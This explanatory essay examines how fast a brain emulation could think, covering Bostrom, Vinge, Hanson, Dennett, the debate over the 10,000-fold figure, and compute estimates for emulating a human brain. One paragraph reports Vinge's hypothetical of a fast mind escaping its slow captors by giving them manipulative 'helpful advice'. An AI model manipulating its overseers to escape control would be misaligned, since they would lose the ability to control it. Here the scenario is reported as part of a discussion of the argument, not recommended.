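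| Fast copy's score | Where the AI's lead over the person comes from |
|---|---|
| 40 | All from its mind, since speed made no difference |
| 55 | Half from speed and half from its mind |
| 70 | All from speed |
| 90 | All from speed, and the human mind is better at this task |

Trying several values of k is safer. If the copy scores 40 at ordinary speed, 58 at 100 times and 60 at 10,000 times, even more speed probably won't bring it to 70 within the hour. If it scores 40, 50 and 65 at those speeds, its score is still climbing and the cause of the remaining gap is unclear.

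"The same hardware" can mean two things. Either the copy gets exactly the AI's chips, which then determine k, or the tester chooses k and supplies as many chips as needed. With equal chips, a loss for the copy is hard to interpret. An emulation has to reproduce the activity of cells, much of which may contribute nothing to the answer, so the copy could lose just because a brain is an inefficient program for a computer to run. A win would be better evidence, because the copy would have overcome that handicap. With k fixed, the experiment tests what a human mind could do with more time, regardless of how much hardware that takes.

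The tester also has to decide whether studying beforehand counts. The AI has already read an enormous amount, but a fast copy could do years' worth of reading before the hour began.

### A year in 53 minutes

A year has about 526,000 minutes, so at k = 10,000 a year of thought takes about 53 minutes. Eight hours of sleep take less than three seconds, and 40 years take 35 hours.

*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's description of such a mind from *Superintelligence*, and the figures in that description are mostly accurate. Bostrom says the mind could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A person reading 250 words a minute needs 400 minutes to read a book of 100,000 words, and a copy running 10,000 times faster needs 2.4 seconds. The thesis claim is also about right, since a four-hour afternoon would give the copy 40,000 hours,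 or 20 years of full-time work. At a million times human speed, an eight-hour day would contain about 900 years, close to the millennium that Bostrom claims.

The exception is Bostrom's example of a friend dropping a teacup, which the fast mind watches fall for several hours. A cup that falls 75 centimetres lands in about 0.39 seconds, or 65 minutes for the fast mind. A three-hour fall would require a drop of nearly six metres.

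### Fast dogs and fast people

Making a mind faster doesn't necessarily make it better. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked of a sped-up dog's mind, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At k = 10,000, those thousand years would take 37 days, and the dog presumably still couldn't prove a theorem in geometry. Vinge called fast thinking alone *weak superhumanity*. He thought *strong superhumanity* would require more than raising the clock speed of a human-equivalent mind, though he found it hard to say what it would be like.

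Vinge thought that even weak superhumanity could be dangerous. He asks us to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than we do. A year for the prisoner is 32 seconds for the masters, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner could, within some years of subjective time, come up with "helpful advice" that would lead to their release. He also expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks outside would feel like 57,000 years to the prisoner.

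Extra time can improve an answer if the method makes use of it. In 1997, IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to match the chess champion Garry Kasparov. In the discussion under his essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil (2024) argues that programs on ordinary computers could have played as well as top humans if they had been allowed far more time per move. Another participant replies that people gained more than programs did when both had longer to think, because people spent the time on the most important lines of play. A chess program examines more positions the longer it runs, but a dog has no comparable method for proving theorems, so extra years of thinking would not help it prove one.

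Humans are somewhere in between. A person with a thousand years could learn mathematics, write things down and invent tools. *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's distinction between tasks that a form of superintelligence can do directly and tasks it can do indirectly, by first creating another form. A fast mind might eventually design a better one. The rules of the experiment should therefore state whether the copy may build an AI and let it do the task. Bostrom wrote for Edge that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, but that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter even more.

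### What the speed would cost

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy of brain emulations, which he calls *ems*. A *kilo-em* runs at 1,000 times human speed and a *milli-em* at one-thousandth. He expects the hardware cost of an em to be roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range.

This is because brains do many slow things at once. Neurons change slowly compared with electronics, so one processor can update thousands of them in turn. To double an em's speed, its owner can use twice as many processors and give each half as many neurons. Eventually the neurons can't be divided any further, or the signals between processors take too long, and extra speed becomes much more expensive. In the chapter *Scales*, Hanson calls the highest speed before this happens the "top cheap" speed, and he has suggested it is perhaps a million times human speed. Raising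 each processor's clock speed would work less well, because energy use would then rise faster than speed.

An em that runs twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but around the same memory, as AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains. Suppose an em at human speed costs $9 an hour for computing and $1 for memory. At 10,000 times human speed, it costs $90,001 an hour but does 10,000 hours of thinking in that time, at about $9 each. At a thousandth of human speed, it costs only about $1.01 an hour but does 3.6 seconds of thinking in that time, which works out at $1,009 per hour of thought.

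The owner of a brain emulation could run 9,000 copies at human speed for the price of one copy at 10,000 times human speed. A claim that an AI beat the emulation on equal hardware is therefore incomplete without the number of copies and their speed.

### Whether speed is part of intelligence

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would probably call the fast copy more intelligent than the person, at least when there is a deadline. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, calls speed "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't understand its surroundings in time to act isn't practically intelligent, however complex it is. He imagines two machines running the same program, one a million times slower and made of beer cans tied together with string. Only the fast one could steer a body through the world. If it took 0.3 seconds to dodge a ball, the slow one would take three and a half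 days. Dennett thinks we might reasonably say that only the fast machine has a mind.

In his view, an intelligent creature's speed matters only relative to its environment. If everything around the creature happened a hundred times more slowly, it could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing.

In *Mind and Baud Rate*, the philosopher Peter Suber (1989) distinguishes the speed at which a mind's parts exchange information from the speed a creature needs to survive, and points out that Dennett's argument concerns only the second. Suber imagines replacing the signals between neurons with pennies that someone carries between pails, which could be light years apart. If a mind depends only on the pattern of exchanges, this mind would be as intelligent as ours but slower, and it wouldn't notice the long gaps between its steps.

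Suber doesn't claim to have proved this. A balloon shrinks when cooling slows the air molecules inside it, and he asks whether a mind might fade in the same way if it were slowed. But he suspects slowness misleads us. In John Searle's Chinese room example, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in it by following written rules. Suber thinks the room seems unintelligent partly because it works so slowly.

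The experiment requires a choice about timing, though it can't settle this dispute. Someone who agrees with Dennett will give the person and the copy the same clock time and count the copy's extra thinking as an advantage. Someone who regards speed as incidental will give the person 10,000 hours for every hour the copy gets, so that both can do the same amount of thinking. They should then score about the same, since they have the same mind. Equal clock time makes sense for testing how well they handle an emergency, and equal thinking time for testing what they can understand.

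Even on Dennett's view, thinking faster than the environment demands adds little. A driver at 100 kilometres an hour who takes 0.3 seconds to react covers about 8 metres before braking, while the fast copy would cover less than a millimetre. Both cars would then need about another 45 metres to stop.

### The argument for 10,000

The figure of 10,000 also appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. Their argument about speed can be set out in four steps:

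1. A processor runs through about 1,000,000,000 clock cycles a second.
2. Allow 1,000 cycles to do the work of one neural spike. The processor can then do the work of 1,000,000 successive spikes a second.
3. An unusually fast neuron spikes about 100 times a second.
4. Since 1,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000, a machine could run human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than a brain does.

The book's phrase "1,000 transistor operations" is easy to misread. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers contains about 20,000 transistors, so 1,000 individual switchings wouldn't be enough for one multiplication. The argument works only if the operations are 1,000 successive clock cycles, with any number of transistors switching during each.

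The inputs are rough. Bostrom's maximum of 200 spikes a second would halve the answer from 10,000 to 5,000, and allowing 10,000 cycles per spike instead of 1,000 would reduce it to 1,000. *Superintelligence 5* gives Bostrom's comparison without this allowance, which makes electronic components ten million times faster than neurons. The allowance of 1,000 cycles, which is a guess, therefore accounts for the whole difference between ten million and 10,000.

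Comparing the speed of parts may seem a strange way to compare the speed of minds. But the time a thought takes can be written as:

**thinking time = number of steps in sequence × time per step**

An emulation goes through the same steps as the brain it copies. If each step takes a ten-thousandth of the time, so does the whole thought, whether it involves fifty successive spikes or five million. An AI with a different design could take many more or far fewer steps. The argument can therefore support a claim about how fast emulations think, but not about how fast a language model does.

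### Clock speed and serial steps

Erdil's essay, which predates the book, objects to using clock speed in this way because a processor can't do anything useful in one cycle. On Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, reading the closest shared memory takes about 30 cycles, and reading the next level takes 200 to 350. AI models mostly do matrix multiplication, which combines a set of signals with a table of connection strengths. An A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 cycles, for any matrix multiplication, and about 100 microseconds for one that makes good use of the chip. A language model has to do many of these in sequence for each token, so Erdil estimates that it is not much faster than a human reader.

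These delays can replace the guess in the book's argument. A neuron that fires 100 times a second spikes every 10 milliseconds. If one matrix multiplication could do the work of a round of spikes, an A100 would be about 2,200 times faster than the brain if each multiplication took 4.5 microseconds, and 100 times faster if each took 100 microseconds. Both figures are generous because a whole brain wouldn't fit on one chip.

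Max Harms defends the book's passage, arguing that critics confuse the total amount of computation with the number of steps that must happen one after another. If each synapse needs twice as much arithmetic, the same machine will take twice as long, but a machine with twice as much hardware may take no longer than before.

A neuron with 7,000 inputs illustrates his point. With a separate circuit for each input, all 7,000 multiplications can happen at once. Adding the results in pairs takes 13 rounds, because each round halves the number left and 2¹³ is 8,192. At eight cycles per step, these 14 sequential steps take 112 cycles, well within the allowance of 1,000. Nobody knows whether a real neuron does something that requires a much longer sequence.

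Harms accepts that moving information might be a bigger bottleneck than processing it, but says this should also favour machines, because signals travel at more than half the speed of light in wires and about 100 metres a second in nerves. But a machine with a lot of parallel hardware is also large, so its signals have further to go. An engineer in the discussion under Erdil's essay calculates that a machine with its own multiplier for each of 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. The engineer thinks such a machine could run one to two million times faster than the brain.

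Erdil answers that a single chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about 2 square kilometres. Light can cross a kilometre about 300,000 times a second, so if all the parts had to be synchronised, the clock could run at no more than about 300,000 cycles a second. This is only 300 times the 1,000 steps a second that the engineer attributes to the brain. The engineer proposes using thousands of smaller chips that don't share a clock, with neighbouring chips working on the same layer of the network. That would help a great deal if most signals stay local, but a thought that depends on distant parts would still be delayed by the time signals take to travel between them.

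Harms is right that a neuron's complexity doesn't by itself limit the speed of an emulation, but Erdil is right that on existing chips, fetching data and coordinating the work take far longer than a clock cycle. The book claims to assume only modern hardware, yet its argument depends on Harms's hypothetical machine. Modern transistors switch fast enough, but nobody has assembled them into a machine that could run a brain at this speed.

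### The argument from power

Max H, another participant in the discussion, defends the comparison with a different argument. A modern processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre, or 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre if it is a millimetre thick. He puts the brain at 10 watts in 1,000 cubic centimetres, or 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre. Below about 5 billion cycles a second, chip designers can increase clock speed fairly directly by using more power. So if someone worked out how to run the brain's computation in silicon, they could presumably run it much faster by using much more power in the same space.

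The ratio of those two densities is 100,000, though Max H has also called 10,000 a reasonable estimate. That would match the book's figure, but the agreement is weak evidence because the ratio depends so much on the power and volume assumed. If the brain uses the more usual figure of 20 watts, the ratio falls to 50,000. Including a centimetre of casing and cooling in the chip's volume would reduce it by about another factor of ten.

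Extra power also doesn't translate directly into extra thinking. Erdil estimates that an H100 does about as much arithmetic per second as a brain, but draws 700 watts instead of 20. Dividing 50,000 by that 35-fold difference in efficiency leaves about 1,400. The brain may run slowly because that gets a lot of thinking out of 20 watts. Running it 10,000 times faster would take 200 kilowatts at its own efficiency, or 7 megawatts at an H100's. Physics seems to allow a very large speed-up, but we can't determine from power alone whether it is 1,000-fold or 100,000-fold.

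Dennett gave a reason why the room for speedup might be much smaller. If molecules inside each neuron do a significant part of the computing, a computer would have to keep up with events far smaller and faster than spikes. He thought this unlikely but not disproved, and was willing to bet that only an organic brain could control a robot as clever in real time as C-3PO from *Star Wars*. He cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100,000 times more than the parallel computers of the 1980s could do. One H100 chip now reaches that rate. If the molecules matter, though, the estimate is too low and the hardware may still be far too slow.

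### Possible speeds and actual machines

*Building a Silicon Brain*, in The Scientist, describes two older projects that show how far actual machines can be from the limits set by physics. A chip from Karlheinz Meier's group at Heidelberg University ran about 100,000 times faster than the brain, but had only 384 artificial neurons. In 2012, Dharmendra Modha simulated more than 500 billion neurons, several times the human number, on a supercomputer with 1.5 million processors, but the simulation ran 1,500 times slower than the brain.

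Neither machine copied a particular person's brain, so neither had a value of k as the thought experiment defines it. The Heidelberg chip is evidence that electronic neurons can be very fast, and Modha's simulation shows how much of that speed a machine can lose when it simulates as many neurons as a whole brain has. Neither team built a machine with the speed of one and the size of the other. Anyone who quotes a value of k should state which machine achieved it, with how many neurons and in how much detail, or say that the number is a theoretical limit.

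### Waiting for the world

A copy that runs 10,000 times faster than a person will spend much of its life waiting. If a colleague takes ten minutes to answer a question, the copy waits 69 days, and if the reply comes the next day, it waits 27 years. *Superintelligence 5* mentions that a fast mind might cope by living in a virtual world or having a very small body. Hanson expects ems who often talk to each other to run at similar speeds. Distance would still be a problem, because if a fifth of a second is the longest pause that feels natural in conversation, two copies at this speed would have to be within 3 kilometres of each other, even with signals travelling at the speed of light.

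Waiting limits how much faster a whole project can go. Computer scientists call the rule *Amdahl's law*:

**speed-up = 1 ÷ (waiting share + thinking share ÷ k)**

The shares are fractions of the time that the project takes at human speed.

The engineer who proposed the dedicated hardware gives the example of designing an engine. Suppose people need ten rounds of design, each taking a decade, and a fast AI does each decade's work in a day. Each round still needs a month to manufacture 1,000 candidate designs and another month to wear them out under heat and heavy load. The ten rounds therefore take a little over 20 months instead of about a century. The engineer calls this a 50-fold speed-up, though it is closer to 60-fold. Manufacturing and testing, which took up only 1.6 per cent of the human project, now take up nearly all the time, so thinking even faster would make almost no difference.

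| Share of the human project spent waiting | Speed-up at k = 10 | At k = 100 | At k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1.6% | 8.7 | 38 | 61 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The table is based on a fast mind organising the project as people do, which is probably too pessimistic. People run an experiment when it saves them months of further thought, but the fast copy can think in almost no time. Another participant argues that the copy would write better simulations, choose each experiment carefully and avoid any process that requires waiting, such as drying paint. The engineer replies that published data leave too much uncertain for simulations to replace physical tests, and that some living cells take weeks to grow into complex structures. At k = 10,000, the copy would experience one week of growth as 192 years of waiting.

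## What emulating a human brain would take

The thought experiment assumes a faithful copy of a person's brain. To make one, scientists would have to record what the brain's neurons do, map how they connect, and build a model that behaves the same way. They can't yet do all of this for a worm with 300 neurons, so any figure for the cost or speed of a human emulation depends on guesses about biology as well as computers.

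### Recording, mapping and modelling

Recording neural activity requires a living brain. Electrodes can pick up individual spikes from up to a few thousand neurons at once. Researchers can instead genetically alter neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. Filming covers many more neurons, but the glow usually changes too slowly to show each spike.

Mapping requires a dead brain. Researchers preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, such as joining two neurons together or splitting one in two. The finished map of neurons and synapses is called a *connectome*. In a newer method, expansion microscopy, researchers swell the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can show its synapses. They can also stain particular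 proteins, which electron microscope images mostly don't reveal.

The model consists of equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs. The connectome determines which neurons affect each other, and recordings help set other values, such as how quickly a neuron recovers after a spike.

The table gives the state of the field according to Zanichelli and colleagues and a 2026 Asimov Press essay by Max Schons, who led their project.

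| Brain | Neurons | Recorded at once | Wiring mapped | Example of a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About half | Complete, in about ten animals | 136 neurons steering a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Tens of thousands | Complete, in both sexes | Whole brain, for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.2% | Part of the visual cortex, with about 230,000 neurons |
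| Human | 86 billion | About 100 with one probe | 1 cubic millimetre, or less than 0.0001% | 86 billion simple neurons with mostly guessed wiring |

Even the entries marked "complete" need careful interpretation. People have corrected only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in the human sample. In the fly model, most of the brain was silent while it processed the taste of sugar, and the model didn't simulate flight, learning or courtship.

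Labour and money are the main limits on mapping. Experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron in the human sample. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google, reportedly makes this correction 84 times as fast, which would still leave a year's work for 1.8 million people. The uncompressed images of one human brain would fill at least 2 zettabytes, about an eighth of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025.

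Recording neural activity faces a harder limit. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can make out individual cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues see no likely way to record all of a mouse's neurons at once, let alone a person's. They propose using small animals to learn how a neuron's structure and proteins determine its activity, and then inferring the activity of larger brains from their maps. The size of a synapse in mouse cortex predicts its strength, which is some evidence for this approach, but nobody has shown that it works for a whole brain.

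Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, with a human one following by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He thinks the human emulation could easily come 20 to 50 years later than that. He also estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, so his forecast for the whole emulation assumes those prices will fall a lot.

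### Why the worm is still unfinished

Scientists published the wiring of the worm C. elegans in 1986, and a chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. If a wiring diagram and computing power were enough, somebody would have emulated the worm decades ago.

One difficulty is that a crawling worm bends and twists too much for software to keep track of its neurons. Another is that neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that spread beyond the synapses. Randi and colleagues measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of worm neurons by switching one neuron on and watching the others. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

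Predicting the worm's activity directly from recordings would take a lot more data. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict about 20 seconds of activity. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

A team that promises to emulate a person from a connectome alone should therefore be able to explain why the same method hasn't worked on the worm, which has 300 neurons.

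### Models that cannot learn

A brain learns largely by changing its synapses. Some changes fade within seconds, while others last for hours, days or longer, and neuroscientists think these lasting changes underlie long-term memory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing needs of two kinds of human brain emulation. Neither includes lasting changes, so neither could form new memories.

If you told such an emulation a phone number, it could repeat it straight away, because the sound would set off a pattern of activity that continues for a while. Once that activity dies down and the brief changes in the synapses fade, every connection is back at the strength it had before you spoke, so no memory of the number remains. Running the emulation 10,000 times faster than a person would only make it forget the number 10,000 times sooner.

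An emulation with fixed synapses could still write down a number to remember it, as a person with severe amnesia might. A language model with fixed connection strengths can also refer back to text it has already produced. But notes can't replace the practice needed to learn a skill such as playing the piano. The emulation might therefore match the person whose brain was copied on a five-minute puzzle but do far worse on a task that takes a week to learn. It also couldn't benefit from the years of study that a fast emulation is supposed to fit into an afternoon.

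An emulation that learns needs a rule for how its synapses change. A common rule strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires up to tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens it if the order is reversed. This rule doesn't reproduce how synapses change when neurons fire at different rates or in bursts. More complicated rules do better, but checking them in a whole brain would require measuring the same synapses before and after days of normal life. The methods that map every synapse destroy the brain, so they can't be used to measure it twice.

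Small errors in the rule could also build up. If the rule made a synapse a further 0.1 per cent too strong every hour and nothing corrected the error, the synapse would be 2.7 times too strong after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A copy running 10,000 times faster than a person would reach that point in six minutes. A copy could therefore pass a short test but become inaccurate during the long run that the experiment needs.

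### Recognising a faithful copy

A simulation can easily pass for an emulation. Suppose a language model is trained on a person's diary, and the person's friends ask it 100 questions, 95 of which the diary covers. The model's invented answers to the other five may also convince them, because only the diarist knows what really happened. A good test would concentrate on questions the diary can't answer.

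The same problem arises with brain activity. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from the mouse visual cortex, and it could predict how the neurons would respond to new films. The network used no information about how the neurons connect, so by the definitions of Zanichelli and colleagues it is a simulation rather than an emulation, however accurate its predictions are.

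ZAPBench, a benchmark for zebrafish larvae, gives a model 10 seconds of activity from over 70,000 neurons and scores its prediction of the next 30 seconds. A simulation could do well on this too. A more revealing test is to interfere with the brain, for example by silencing one group of neurons, and check whether the same change has the same effect in the model. A model that has only learned the usual patterns will probably fail when the cause of a pattern changes.

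We also can't expect an emulation to match a brain perfectly, because a brain doesn't respond identically each time. If a neuron fires between 8 and 12 times whenever an animal sees a certain picture, a copy that fires 11 times is as accurate as we can expect, but 20 would be an error. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested tolerating differences smaller than this natural variation, though differences in a few neurons can grow as those neurons affect others.

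An emulation's behaviour needs to be tested separately from its neural activity. Zador and colleagues propose putting a virtual animal in unfamiliar surroundings and checking whether it behaves like the real one, which for a beaver might include building a dam. A model could pass this test without working like a brain internally, so showing that an emulation is faithful requires evidence from both neural activity and behaviour.

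In his Asimov Press essay, Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic rather than copies of specific people, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. Researchers could then compare an emulation's score with the scores of a group of people, but not with that of a single person it was copied from. That comparison would no longer separate one person's mind from the speed of their brain.

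### Why estimates of computing power differ so much

Zanichelli and colleagues report that Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s. One H100 might be enough for the lowest estimate, while the highest would take about a million billion of them.

The estimates differ mostly because they assume different levels of biological detail. In the 2008 paper, the estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model that treats neurons in groups and 10¹⁸ for one with individual spiking neurons. It rises to 10²² for a model that tracks the electrical behaviour of each neuron's parts, and to 10³⁰ for one that also tracks where groups of proteins are inside the cells.

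Extra detail is so expensive because it increases every term in the calculation:

**FLOP/s = number of parts × operations per update × updates per second**

A more detailed model has more parts, each part needs more complicated equations, and small parts often change faster. If the number of parts, the computation per update and the number of updates per second each rise by a factor of 100, the total computation rises by a factor of a million.

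Simulating the simplest model of a spiking neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of brain time. A model that represents the flow of charged particles through the neuron's membrane can take over 1,000. Simulating individual atoms takes so much computation that even powerful machines can usually simulate no more than a few millionths of a second, so nobody expects to emulate a brain that way.

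Zanichelli and colleagues think that experiments on small animals will have to settle how much detail a faithful copy needs. Until then, the computing power an emulation needs has no single value, and anyone who quotes a figure should say what the model includes.

### A worked estimate

In a fairly detailed model, each of 86 billion neurons has five electrical compartments, and the strength of each of 170 trillion synapses can change temporarily. The computer updates the whole model every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, or 10,000 times per simulated second.

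1. If a synapse needs 8 operations per update, that is 80,000 FLOP/s. All the synapses together need 1.36 × 10¹⁹.
2. If a neuron needs 345 operations per update, that is 3.45 million FLOP/s. All the neurons together need 3 × 10¹⁷.
3. The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and 98 per cent of it is for synapses.
4. An H100 does 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, so the model needs about 209,000 of them.

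The allowance for neurons is reasonable, since Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s for each neuron in a mouse. The total also fits the rough figure of 10¹⁹ in Schons's Asimov Press essay, but he led the project, so the essay isn't independent confirmation. The synapse figure is more doubtful. Estimates of the number of synapses range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, so the total could easily be several times higher.

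An H100's headline speed is about 15 times the one used here, but it comes from circuits designed to multiply dense tables of numbers, which are of little use for simulating a brain's scattered connections. Zanichelli and colleagues claim that a human emulation would not be beyond xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s when they described it. They put its theoretical speed at over 100 exaFLOP/s (one exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s). At the lower speed per chip, the cluster would reach 6.7 exaFLOP/s, less than half of what the model needs.

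The figure of 209,000 also leaves out the need to fetch each synapse from memory for every update. At 16 bytes per synapse, fetching 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second would take about 9 million H100s, because one H100 can read only about 3 terabytes a second.

Most of those updates do nothing. Human neurons often average between 0.5 and 4 spikes a second in recordings, so a given synapse receives no signal in nearly every step. An *event-driven* model calculates a synapse's new state only when a spike arrives. At one spike a second and 100 operations per spike, this reduces the computation per synapse from 80,000 FLOP/s to 100 FLOP/s, and the total for the brain to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

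That is a reduction by a factor of about 44. Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven modelling to save several orders of magnitude even in their more detailed scenario. But with these inputs it can reduce computation by a factor of at most about 47, because the neurons still need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s however little computation the synapses need.

Memory capacity is now the main constraint, because the computer has to store every synapse whether or not it is active:

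| What the machine has to store | Memory | H100s, at 80 gigabytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 170 trillion synapses, without lasting learning | 2.7 petabytes | 34,000 |
| The same, with twice the data per synapse so that it can learn | 5.4 petabytes | 68,000 |
| The same, using shorter numbers where possible | about 3.5 petabytes | about 44,000 |
| Half of the synapses, keeping the strongest | about 1.8 petabytes | about 22,000 |
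| A quarter of the synapses | about 0.9 petabytes | about 11,000 |

A range of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s is therefore plausible for this model, but the lower half requires that we can delete most of the brain's weaker synapses without changing the person, which nobody has shown. Schons also arrives at 20,000 chips, but for the simplest possible neurons and on much better hardware than earlier simulations had, so the match is partly luck.

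### How fast it could run

To run at human speed, the machine must complete each 0.1-millisecond step within 0.1 milliseconds, or 100 microseconds. With 20,000 H100s, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them, using faster 16-bit arithmetic. The chips must then exchange spikes before any of them can start the next step.

This set-up can run at most at about 5 times human speed. At that speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 microseconds for everything besides simulating the neurons. At 10 times human speed, a step lasts only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the chips to finish simulating even the neurons.

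The real limit is probably lower, because the chips also need time to fetch synapses from memory. Suppose half the synapses remain, each receives one spike a second, and each spike requires the chip to move 64 bytes. Each chip then moves 27 megabytes per step, which takes 9 microseconds at its full memory speed. Because active synapses are scattered through memory, though, a chip may manage only 10 to 30 per cent of that speed. Fetching would then take 30 to 90 microseconds, and the emulation would run at about 1 to 3 times human speed. If neurons averaged 4 spikes a second, it would be slower than the person.

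Adding chips would reduce the work each one does, but they would still have to wait for data from each other. A message between machines takes about a microsecond, which is as long as a whole step at 100 times human speed. At 10,000 times human speed, a step would last 10 nanoseconds, and light travels only 3 metres in that time. A machine that fast would need a completely different design from a warehouse full of H100s.

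Renting 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour each costs $40,000 an hour. At 1 to 5 times human speed, an hour of the emulation's thinking costs $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times as much as a person paid $200 an hour. If the emulation might need 10,000 to 40,000 chips, the range widens to $4,000 to $80,000. These figures exclude the cost of scanning the brain.

Newer chips will speed up brain emulation less than their peak arithmetic speeds would imply. Zanichelli and colleagues cite evidence that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6 times and that of connections between chips 1.4 times. Over ten years, arithmetic would become about 240 times faster, memory 10 times faster and connections 5 times faster. An emulation limited by the speed of moving data would improve at the slower rates.

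### The largest simulation so far

In 2024, Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, the same type of chip as the H100. According to Asimov Press, the model ran at 1/120 of real time and simulated about five minutes of brain activity, which would have taken about ten hours at that speed. It was slow mainly because the chips spent their time waiting for signals from one another.

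The model simulated a brain-sized network but did not emulate the brain it was based on. Its neurons averaged about 600 synapses each, far fewer than real ones. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and such scans are much too coarse to show individual neurons.

At $2 per GPU-hour, an hour of simulated brain activity would have cost about $3.4 million. The simulation ran at a measured 1/120 of human speed. The "roughly human speed" in the worked estimate above is a forecast that depends on a more detailed model running at least 120 times as fast on a similar number of chips. Better hardware and event-driven software might achieve that, but nobody has demonstrated it at this scale.

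### How much computing the thinking itself needs

Much of what an emulation copies may not help the person think, so it may be better to ask how much computing would be enough to do the same tasks by any method. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith took four approaches to this question in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020).

Carlsmith's *mechanistic method* counts the signals that seem to matter. If a brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and each spike takes 1 to 100 operations to process, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The estimate leaves out the thousands of updates a second in which nothing happens.

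The *functional method* estimates the computing power needed to match the whole brain by scaling up from a part whose job a computer can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in the 1990s that a program could match the retina with about a billion instructions a second. The brain is roughly 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, so scaling by weight gives around 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. The method's weakness is that the retina may be unusually easy to replace, and a program that matches its output may not match everything it does.

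The *limit method* uses physics to estimate the most computation a brain could do. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than that. The true number could be far lower, because nothing suggests that neurons come close to this limit.

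Carlsmith's fourth approach, the *communication method*, is based on how much information the brain moves around. He thought it promising but didn't get a firm number from it. Overall, he judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance with the right software, though he didn't claim that anyone knows how to write that software. He gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s would be needed.

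AI Impacts tried to measure the brain's communication in *traversed edges per second* (TEPS), a benchmark of how quickly a computer can follow connections through a large network. It counted each spike crossing a synapse as one traversed edge and estimated 18 trillion to 640 trillion TEPS for the human brain. IBM's Sequoia supercomputer had reached about 23 trillion TEPS, slightly above the low estimate and about 1/28 of the high one.

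Unlike FLOP/s, TEPS reflects the problem that slowed the Fudan simulation. But it counts each signal equally and doesn't measure what a neuron does with it, so a computer could match the brain's TEPS and still lack the arithmetic capacity to process the signals. The brain's TEPS could also overstate what thinking requires if many spikes are redundant.

### Which way the estimates err

The emulation in the worked example needs 14,000 times Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s before any savings, and about 320 times that estimate with event-driven synapses. The two estimates could both be right, because emulating the brain may be as wasteful as simulating a multiplying circuit transistor by transistor. A program that tracked each of the circuit's roughly 20,000 transistors would need at least 20,000 operations to do one multiplication.

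The computing power needed to emulate a brain is a poor measure of how much a person's thinking requires, and is usually too high. Dividing an AI company's computing power by 10¹⁹ could therefore make its machines look far weaker relative to people than they are. But 10¹⁹ may be too low for an actual emulation, because it leaves out hormones, most chemical signalling and the brain's other cells.

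Carlsmith's figure could instead be too low if lasting changes in synapses or events inside neurons contribute much more to the brain's computation than he allows. Even if the figure is right, it is only the computing power needed to run software that nobody has written, so an H100 alone is not enough to reproduce a mind.

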